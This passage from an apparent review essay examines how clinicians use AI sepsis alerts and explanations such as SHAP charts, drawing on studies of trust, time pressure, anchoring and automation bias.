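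Some of that difference may come from the patients. Clinicians are more likely to confirm an alert when sepsis is obvious, and they would probably treat those patients sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, but a health record doesn't include everything a physician sees at the bedside.

### Did trust come from experience?

Both accounts seem to support the claim that clinicians learn to trust a model more through experience, local testing and working relationships than through explanations of how it works. Duke's nurses said their trust grew as patients the model had flagged turned out to have sepsis. In the Hopkins follow-up study, clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, although some may have been keener on the tool from the start.

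Physicians at Duke trusted Sepsis Watch less than the nurses did, partly because of their experience with it. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a Sepsis Watch call about them, and had received false alarms about patients with chronic lung disease. Some physicians said they needed to know how and why the model had made its prediction.

Another physician was convinced that ordering blood cultures would trigger a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the alert only reflected what the physician already suspected. The nurse on the phone couldn't confirm or correct this theory, but a list of the factors behind the score might have let the physician check it. I think this is the best argument for explanations in either hospital's interviews.

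Experience seems to build trust only when the alerts are usually correct and give clinicians new information. Duke's physicians asked for this kind of evidence, namely feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed but the model had detected.

The nurses differed from the physicians in more than experience. They had in-person training, the developers gave them data on the program's success, and three of the eight had helped design it. At both hospitals, people who had built the tool helped write the account of how clinicians received it.

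Neither hospital compared alerts with and without reasons. Every clinician at Hopkins could see the stars, so the interviews can't show whether trust would have grown without them. Duke gave clinicians no explanation of the score, and whether one would have persuaded the physicians is unknown. Comparing the two hospitals can't isolate the effect of explanations, because they also differed in who received the alerts, when the alerts arrived and how accurate they were. A hospital could test this effect by hiding the stars on a random half of alerts, then comparing how quickly physicians treated patients with sepsis and how often they treated patients for sepsis who didn't have it.

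The second comparison would show whether the stars made physicians too trusting. Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, before they adjusted. Too little trust is also a problem. In the Hopkins follow-up study, clinicians confirmed only 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis, and they dismissed more of these alerts when key symptoms were missing. A good reason for the alert might have helped most when those symptoms were missing, but interviews about trust can't show whether it would have.

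### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

The Duke and Hopkins interviews are more than seven years old, and sepsis models have since become ordinary hospital software. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of a model from Epic Systems, a health records company. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four, but false alarms remained common. At a threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

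The score needed to reach that threshold ranged from 14 to 37. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in the other three health systems. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. Duke and Hopkins clinicians had also valued this kind of local testing.

Many clinicians find sepsis alerts unhelpful. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), 42 of 80 trainee doctors said neither their hospital's sepsis alert nor its accompanying advisor tool was helpful. Among the 67 who found at least one unhelpful, 75% complained of alerts for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, 69% said the right orders were already in place, and 51% said an alert on opening the chart disrupted their work. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive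 Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) likewise rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or learned anything new from them.

Showing the reasons for an alert could help with some of these complaints. If an alert listed fast breathing as its main factor, a physician who knew that the patient had chronic lung disease could dismiss it quickly. But showing reasons can't make an alert useful to a physician who has already ordered the treatment.

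False alarms also make the reasons given for an alert less worth reading. If four in five alerts are false, a physician who reads the reasons for every alert will mostly be reading about patients who don't have sepsis. Those reasons may still look plausible, since a high lactate is a sensible cause for concern even in these patients. She could easily conclude that the reasons don't help her tell true alerts from false ones, and stop reading them.

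These recent studies provide much more evidence about how clinicians react to alerts than about whether they read the explanations. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, lists opaque algorithms and frequent false alarms among the causes of distrust, so health professionals still want explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found explanations in 64 studies. Most of these explanations described the model's general behavior instead of helping with a particular patient, and few of the studies showed how an explanation would change what clinicians do.

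Clinicians may benefit more from information about a model's overall performance, which they can learn before a shift, when no patient is waiting. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) argues that they need to know whether a model's risk estimates match reality, what trade-offs its alert threshold involves, and that false alarms are inevitable, but don't need to know in detail how the model works. Duke's Model Facts sheet was an early attempt to provide such information. The differences among Wong and colleagues' four health systems suggest that each hospital would need its own version.

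## Experiments that put decisions against the clock

The physicians interviewed at Duke and Hopkins were short of time, but nobody controlled how much time they had, so their interviews can't show how time pressure changes the use of AI advice. In a few experiments, researchers have set the time limit themselves. None of the experiments described here gave clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation, both under a time limit and without one. Most recruited members of the public, and the two that recruited pathologists or trainees never showed them AI advice without an explanation.

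Time limits make unaided clinicians less accurate. In *The PERFORM Study*, obstetrics and gynecology residents got 73.2% of answers right without a time limit and 49.6% with one (56.5% after an adjustment for harder questions). Time pressure also reduces how much outside help improves accuracy. Participants in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* answered clinical questions alone, then again with a literature search. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure, but by only 10 under high pressure.

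AI advice is different because it arrives as a finished answer. Someone in a hurry might ignore it to save time reading, or accept it to avoid having to work out the answer themselves.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Psychologists have a reason to expect people under time pressure to accept an AI's advice. In anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, the first figure or answer a person sees has too much influence on their final judgment. People adjust away from this anchor, but adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. With less time, they stop sooner and closer to the anchor.

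*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) expresses this as a weighting of three sources of evidence:

final odds = (case data)^α × (AI advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each ratio in brackets measures how strongly the source favors one answer over the other. Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, and anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1.

Suppose a physician initially considers a patient equally likely to be stable or deteriorating. Her examination favors "stable" by 4 to 1, and an alert favors "deteriorating" by 3 to 1. With correct weights, the odds of deterioration are 3/4, and she judges the patient stable. If β rises to 1.5, the alert counts as 5.2 to 1 and the odds become 1.3. She now judges the patient to be deteriorating, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

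To test whether people anchor less on an AI's prediction when they have more time, the researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers practiced on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and saw the AI's predictions without explanations. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that a participant who had learned the task could catch the error. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

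A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving more time to the cases where it was expected to help most. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, with a label showing which applied. When the AI's confidence was low and its prediction was wrong, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw AI predictions. But people who never saw a prediction got 61.8% of the same cases right. This suggests that even with extra time, the certainty scores clinicians ask for would undo only part of the anchoring.

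### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested the downsides of this approach when people are in a hurry. The participants were members of the public who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens.

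Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure combined with migraine, thirst and bloating required tranquilizers. The AI recommended a medicine and gave the intermediate step, here low blood pressure, as its explanation. Participants could check that step against the rules, which is much easier than checking a SHAP score. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

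Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, one timer counted down the whole session, and another tracked a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange and then red. Participants could exceed the 60 seconds.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. When advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked against the timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so some of the results without timers came from people still affected by the earlier time pressure.

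Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people spent 20 minutes either with timers or without.

| | Seconds per alien, no timers → timers | Accuracy | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own decision first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

This time, showing the advice first significantly increased over-reliance. The increase did little damage to accuracy, partly because over-reliance here included accepting a second-best medicine, which still earned half a point.

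Deciding first takes longer because people can't just check whether the advice looks right and move on. They have to solve the puzzle and then read the advice as well. Without timers, participants in the second experiment seem to have done most of the work of solving the puzzle even when they saw the advice first, and deciding first added only 3 seconds. With timers, it added 14 seconds, enough to reduce the number of aliens someone would treat in 20 minutes from about 29 to about 22.

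In the task with alien patients, showing the advice first seems better under time pressure, since accuracy was about the same and participants treated more patients. An emergency department might reasonably choose differently, because a wrong drug there can do far more harm than a 14-second delay. It could also ask clinicians to decide before seeing the advice only in difficult cases. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants who saw both arrangements, the half who over-relied most scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice first and 70% when they decided first. The other half gained nothing from the delay. However, it is hard to know in advance which cases and which people need slowing down.

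The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it comes. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people always made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Shortening the time for that first decision had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less. Clinicians with little time to reconsider may likewise keep their first answer.

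These experiments can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because every participant who saw an explanation also saw the advice. The participants also needed no medical knowledge, and their decisions couldn't harm anyone. Researchers have also tested the order of advice among physicians making skin diagnoses, but the alien experiments remain the clearest test of how that order affects decision time.

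### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, usually by eye because counting takes too long. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor DNA.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. Two other papers, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), analyze the same 28 people, so the three papers count as one experiment.

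Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images alone, and did so again two weeks later with an AI. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had calculated that entering an answer took at least about seven seconds, but pilot testers found a seven-second limit too short. The image blurred after three quarters of the countdown, but the expert could still submit an estimate after time ran out.

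The AI's estimate always came with an explanation. The screen showed the tumor cell and the non-tumor cell that the AI had classified most confidently, as examples. Experts could also switch on colored dots that marked every cell it had detected. Rosbach and colleagues chose example cells partly because they expected pictures to suit people under stress. That is a sensible guess, but no group saw the estimate alone, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures helped.

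The AI's estimates made the experts more accurate on average. Without the AI, they were off by 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 when they didn't. With it, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2.

The researchers also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert whose own estimate had been correct switched to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's wrong advice. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 each. But in those cases the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it.

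The larger errors may be real, but each condition had only 19 cases, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It would be higher as a share of only those assessments in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgment.

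Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a lot, and an expert's estimate for the same image might have crossed the 25% threshold two weeks later even without AI. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

In another 29 assessments, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side of 25% to the right side. So when experts crossed 25% to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though their average error fell. Average error can fall through many small corrections that change nothing for the patient, even as a few larger mistakes change which test result a doctor can trust.

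The evidence that the countdown increased reliance is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a small but statistically significant increase. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI's estimate was 40%, the expert's final answer would be about 31% instead of 30%. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered reliance by about 0.06, roughly as much as the countdown raised it.

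When experts' first estimate was wrong, they also gave the AI's wrong estimate more weight if it erred in the same direction and was close to their own than if the two were far apart. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Perhaps experts in a hurry relied on the AI without much comparing its answer with their own.

A countdown on each image creates artificial time pressure. The researchers acknowledge that in a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

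### An hour for 100 slides

An older test came closer to that kind of pressure. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, Song, Zou and colleagues (2020) gave 12 trainee pathologists an hour to judge 100 slides as malignant or benign, an average of 36 seconds per slide. In trial runs, an experienced pathologist had needed 40 minutes and a trainee 52.

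Twelve trainees read slides in three groups of four. One group used microscopes, one used digital slides, and one used digital slides with an AI that gave a probability of cancer and a heatmap that trainees could turn on and off with the space bar. All three groups had a time limit in the morning and none in the afternoon. The AI group was more accurate than the other groups in both sessions, by between 0.8 and 6 percentage points. Under the time limit, the share of cancers caught by the group using digital slides without AI fell by 16 percentage points, while the AI group's results changed less.

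With four people in a group, one careful or careless trainee can shift the average a lot. The trainees also changed groups over the break, so the morning and afternoon results for "the AI group" came from different people. The heatmap and the probability always appeared together, so either could account for the benefit. The test is still of historical interest because it suggested early on that AI might be most useful to pathologists when they are rushed.

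### Varying the explanation as well as the time

Researchers have to vary both the time limit and the explanations to find out whether a time limit makes explanations less useful. Haduong and Smith (2024) did this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with 302 members of the public who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55% of these judgements right, which is barely better than chance.

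Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with highlighted words, or with a written rationale from ChatGPT. For some reviews, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong about half of the reviews.

Written rationales made people significantly more accurate than either highlights or no explanation. But under the time limit, people with written rationales became significantly worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants rushed more than the limit required. They took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, although the limit would have allowed 30.

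This fits the idea that a rationale helps only people who have time to read it. However, in a second statistical analysis, neither explanations nor pressure clearly affected how often participants accepted correct advice, and both were linked to rejecting wrong advice less often. As in Hou and Wang's survey, the rationales came from a language model that had not made the prediction, and ChatGPT could have justified the opposite answer too.

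More time doesn't necessarily make an explanation useful, either. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, participants screened job applicants' resumes with AI advice and heatmaps. The explanations did not improve their performance when they had 60 seconds per resume. Many complained of time pressure, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit. The explanations still made no difference. Some participants had found the heatmaps too complicated.

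| Experiment | Tested clinicians | Varied the time | Compared advice with and without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | No | Yes | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, trainees | Yes | No |
| Haduong and Smith | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* | No | Yes, across two experiments | Yes |

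No row has a yes in all three columns, so none of these experiments tests the plausible claim that time pressure stops clinicians from benefiting from explanations.

### How long an explanation takes to read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set no time limit but measured how much time explanations took. They analyzed data from 283 people, none of them clinicians, who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The explanations showed feature attributions as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

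People took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. Those times include thinking and clicking as well as reading.

People often read very little. They spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them in that case, so they had little reason to check the explanation.

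The formats that took longest were also the most persuasive, but they did little to help people tell when the AI was right. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Those with AI experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

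A hypothetical shift with 60 alerts illustrates what the reading times might mean on a ward. The example assumes that a clinician spends 4 seconds on an alert without an explanation, the baseline in Spillner and colleagues' statistical model, and that the ratios for lay people also apply to clinicians.

| What the alert shows | Seconds per alert | Minutes per shift | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
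| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Highlights | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Bar chart | 12.8 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Text | 16.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Twelve minutes is a small part of a 12-hour shift, but it is split into 60 pieces, many of which come while the clinician is doing something else. At Duke's rate of false alarms, nearly ten of those minutes would be wasted. The clinician may also make less effort as the shift goes on, since use of a language-model tool fell over the shift in one busy emergency department.

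The ratios would probably be misleading for alerts that already take much longer to handle. A clinician who spends 30 seconds checking the chart won't need two minutes when a paragraph is added to the alert. The extra 12 seconds is a better guide than the factor of four, though a longer or more technical paragraph would take more time. For comparison, physicians in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* took about five and a half minutes per consultation without the AI and 35 seconds longer with it.

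A clinician could save most of the reading time by opening an explanation only when she disagrees with the alert. If she disagreed 12 times in the shift, text explanations would add about two and a half minutes instead of 12 minutes. The participants in the dropout study did something similar without being told to. The risk is that she would skip the explanation whenever she and the AI had made the same mistake. The pathologists were especially ready to accept wrong advice when it was close to their own wrong estimate.

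## Charts of which patient factors drove a prediction

One of the first tests of charts of patient factors used data from the operating room. Scott Lundberg, who helped develop SHAP, also worked on Prescience, a system that warns anesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall. A standard monitor shows the fall only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's model, which was built from records of about 53,000 procedures. The model estimates the risk over the next five minutes and shows which factors raised or lowered it.

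In one example, the patient's odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. An anesthesiologist can't change a patient's weight during surgery but can adjust the ventilator, so the breakdown seems more useful than the overall figure alone.

Five anesthesiologists rated the risk of low oxygen at moments from replayed surgeries, with Prescience's help for about half of those moments. Their score was how often they gave a higher rating to a moment that led to low oxygen than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. They scored 66% unaided and 78% with Prescience.

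The anesthesiologists always saw the risk and its explanation together, so either could have produced the improvement. The explanation may have done little. Prescience alone scored 81%, and Lundberg and colleagues infer that the anesthesiologists were more likely to be wrong than right when they moved away from its estimate. If the explanations had helped them spot the system's mistakes, they should have done at least as well as Prescience alone. But they were working from recorded data, and in a real operating room they might know things that Prescience didn't.

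The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) claimed that knowing the reasons for a prediction "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions", but its experiment tested only predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, makes the same case for charts that warn of low blood pressure, arguing that a clinician who sees only a probability of 78% can't tell what to change. It adds that researchers still need to test whether acting on such explanations improves outcomes.

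### Weight of advice

Many experiments on AI advice measure how far it moves people. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the AI's that the person ends up covering:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient has a 20% chance of needing a blood transfusion, and a model's estimate is 60%. If she settles on 40%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If seeing a chart leads her to settle on 50% instead, it is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. The pathologists' movement toward the AI's tumor estimates was the same kind of measure.

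The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the right answer, so the surgeon's weight of advice rose by the same amount whether the chart helped or hurt. The chart helped if the best estimate for this patient was 60%, but it doubled her error from 10 points to 20 if the best estimate was 30%.

Whether giving the model's prediction more weight helps on average depends on how accurate the model is compared with the doctor. The table assumes that the surgeon's typical error is 10 points, that neither her estimates nor the model's are consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated.

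| Model's typical error | Surgeon's final error at a weight of 0.5 | At a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 points | 11.2 | 15.2 |

A chart that raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 makes her more accurate only in the top row. In the bottom row, she would have done better without the model.

Hur and colleagues' 2025 experiment on blood transfusion before surgery, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, compared a prediction alone, the prediction with a SHAP chart, and the prediction with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The Prescience test lacked such a comparison. Higher acceptance, trust or usability would still not mean that decisions had become more accurate.

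A chart's usability may have little to do with whether it improves decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts for their colors, bars and quick overview. But one said "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and several found the units unclear until somebody explained them. Some also wanted the chart to include normal ranges, because a long bar doesn't show whether the patient's value is abnormal.

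### The same score with and without charts

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) measured decisions as well as opinions. They asked 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET scored each patient from 0 to 3 and recommended admission for scores above 1.

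For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot of past patients' scores and outcomes. The plot included people with low scores who had died, so participants could see that the tool made mistakes.

Each of the two sets of five patients included one whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharging. The tool assessed only how severe COVID-19 was likely to be, but these two patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy.

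| | Score only | Score with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 15 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| Median time when the decision matched the advice | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Median time when it didn't | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Four fewer participants followed the wrong advice when they had the charts. That is encouraging, but the charts may not explain the difference, because the two patients were different and everyone saw the cases in the same order. Christine, the patient with charts, may have been easier to recognize as needing admission than Daniel, the patient without them. Even with charts, nearly half of the participants would have sent Christine home. The charts covered only COVID-19 risk, so participants had to notice for themselves what the charts left out.

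Wysocki and colleagues interpret the decision times as a sign of confirmation bias. They think the charts reassure people who already agree with the tool, so they decide quickly, and make people who disagree think for longer. They acknowledge that practice or fading interest could also explain the faster agreement. Practice wouldn't explain the slower disagreement, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study also didn't record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so those who agreed could include people whom the chart had persuaded.

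Total decision time was about the same with and without charts, but in the student-dropout experiment, a bar chart tripled the time people spent on their final choice. Reading a patient's history probably took up most of the decision time, so any time spent on the chart would be hard to detect.

Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants said they were interested in knowing which features contributed to a recommendation. But their average ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding afterward were no better with the charts than without. With the charts, about a third were more satisfied and about a quarter were less satisfied, while 22% felt more reassured and 35% felt less reassured. The clearest hint of a benefit was that about half found the tool more helpful with charts when they were unsure what to do, though the overall change just missed statistical significance.

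### Feature charts against other information about the model

A hospital that decides against SHAP charts could still show clinicians something else about the model. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, compared three options with 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each participant judged four patients from their symptoms and a photograph of the throat, with the help of the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. They then judged four more with an AI's answer and one of these additions:

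- the AI's accuracy statistics, next to those of a rapid strep test
- a bar chart of how far redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had contributed to the answer
- four earlier cases, two that looked similar and had the predicted result, and two with the opposite result

| What participants saw | Strep cases identified | Patients without strep correctly identified | Patients without strep sent for a test | Trust (out of 7) |
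|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 30% | 4.95 |
| AI with accuracy statistics | 62% | 77% | 45% | 4.65 |
| AI with feature chart | 60% | 65% | 51% | 4.62 |
| AI with earlier cases | 62% | 90% | 40% | 4.82 |

The feature chart did not beat the accuracy statistics on any of these measures. The only statistically significant difference among the three AI groups in the table was that participants shown earlier cases were better at recognizing patients without strep than those shown the feature chart.

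The paper's title refers to an improvement over the Centor score, most of which probably didn't come from explanations. For patients who had strep, the Centor score gave a likelihood of only 11% to 17%. A clinician who reads 17% as "probably not" will wrongly answer no. The AI displayed "positive". No group saw the AI's answer by itself, so the statistics group is the closest to a prediction-only arm.

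The AI was also a mock-up that always gave the right answer, so agreeing with it was the same as being accurate. Participants agreed with it 69% of the time when shown statistics, 63% with the feature chart and 76% with earlier cases. The success of earlier cases may depend on this setup. The researchers picked the similar-looking cases by hand, and because the AI was never wrong, those cases always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

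Participants followed the AI more often than the Centor score but trusted it less when it came with statistics or a feature chart. In those two groups, they also sent more patients without strep for a test. A remote service exists partly to spare people that trip, so a chart that leaves clinicians uneasy about a correct answer makes the service less useful.

### When half the predictions are wrong

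In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, with an AI's predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. Only half the predictions were right, and the clinicians knew that some were wrong. For every patient, they saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that can be read as if-then rules, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the patient's characteristics and the outcome depend on one another.

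The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 judgments. The prediction was correct in 50 of the 100, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%. They were therefore right in at most 64 judgments, compared with the 50 they would have gotten right by always agreeing.

A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest that many of the patients with wrong predictions were borderline cases. Clinicians also didn't decide before seeing the prediction, so some may have reached the same answer unaided. The five correct predictions always came first, which could have led clinicians to trust the tool before they saw the wrong ones.

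SHAP was the most popular format, but the study can't show that it led to better decisions than the others. For each patient, clinicians said only once whether they agreed with the prediction, after seeing all three explanations. No clinician saw a prediction without explanations, so it isn't clear whether the explanations caused the high agreement.

Preferences varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36%. One emergency physician said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors already use. The two clinicians who thought aloud averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. The researchers suggest that the extra effort of reading a tree might encourage critical thinking and that SHAP's simplicity might encourage over-reliance. That is reasonable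 to test, but both of these clinicians had studied all three formats and still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

### Explaining an insulin dose

The insulin study did include a prediction-only arm. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared eight clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with a recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The further reduction of 0.12 units with the explanation is equivalent to moving one dose in eight one unit closer to the panel's, and it was not statistically significant.

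Clinicians also saw the same patients in all three conditions, at least a week apart, with the explained dose last, so some of that 0.12 may come from seeing the same patient for the third time. Their confidence rose with each condition, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 to 8.5.

The explanations gave pairs of inputs their own scores, whereas an ordinary SHAP chart splits a joint effect between two bars. The developers also added rules that forced explanations to fit medical knowledge. With the rules, experts judged 74% of the items in an explanation fully correct, up from 53%.

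The rules may have made the explanations less faithful to the model, because they changed the explanations but not the model itself. One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The developers called that an error, and with the new rules the explanation showed the combination raising the dose. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the new rules hid a fault in the model that the original explanation had revealed.

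The study also tested whether clinicians pay attention to the content of explanations. For ten patients, the researchers secretly shuffled the factors and their scores so that the explanations made no sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. This is fairly good evidence that the clinicians were reading the explanations and not just feeling reassured by having them. But the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may have come from doctors reasonably becoming less confident when they saw nonsensical explanations.

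### Junior and senior clinicians

In the insulin study, only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the explained dose than with no AI; the four seniors' accuracy barely changed. The kidney and obstetrics study found a hint of the opposite, so these results don't establish that factor charts help beginners most.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested AICare, which shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, a ranked list of the factors behind it, and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary record. The researchers had usable timing recordings for only 12 of the clinicians and compared accuracy for only eight, all from one kidney department.

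| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient, 9 seniors | 114 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Time per patient, 3 juniors | 111 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Accuracy, 5 seniors | 56% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 3 juniors | 73% | 60% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. With five patients per person in each condition, the juniors' correct answers fell from 11 out of 15 to 9, and the seniors' rose from 14 out of 25 to 20, which matched the AI's accuracy of 80%.

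The recordings showed a clearer difference in how seniors and juniors used the charts. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and looked through more of the factor list. The researchers describe the seniors as testing the AI's logic and the juniors as using it to structure their own thinking. They also warn that juniors might come to accept the AI's conclusions without checking them. Only three juniors took part, so one or two people's habits could account for the whole pattern.

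Checking the factors sometimes changed what clinicians thought about the patient or the AI. One kidney specialist said the weight AICare gave to sodium and a hormone she didn't usually focus on had "opened up my thinking". A chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease when the record showed none, and said a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. She caught the error because she had the record in front of her and took the time to compare it with the summary.

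## Drug and fluid dosing in intensive care, with eye tracking

Doctors can't check a recommended dose of fluid or blood-pressure medication for sepsis the way the chief physician checked AICare's summary, by comparing it with the patient's record. The record doesn't contain the right dose, and experts disagree about what it is.

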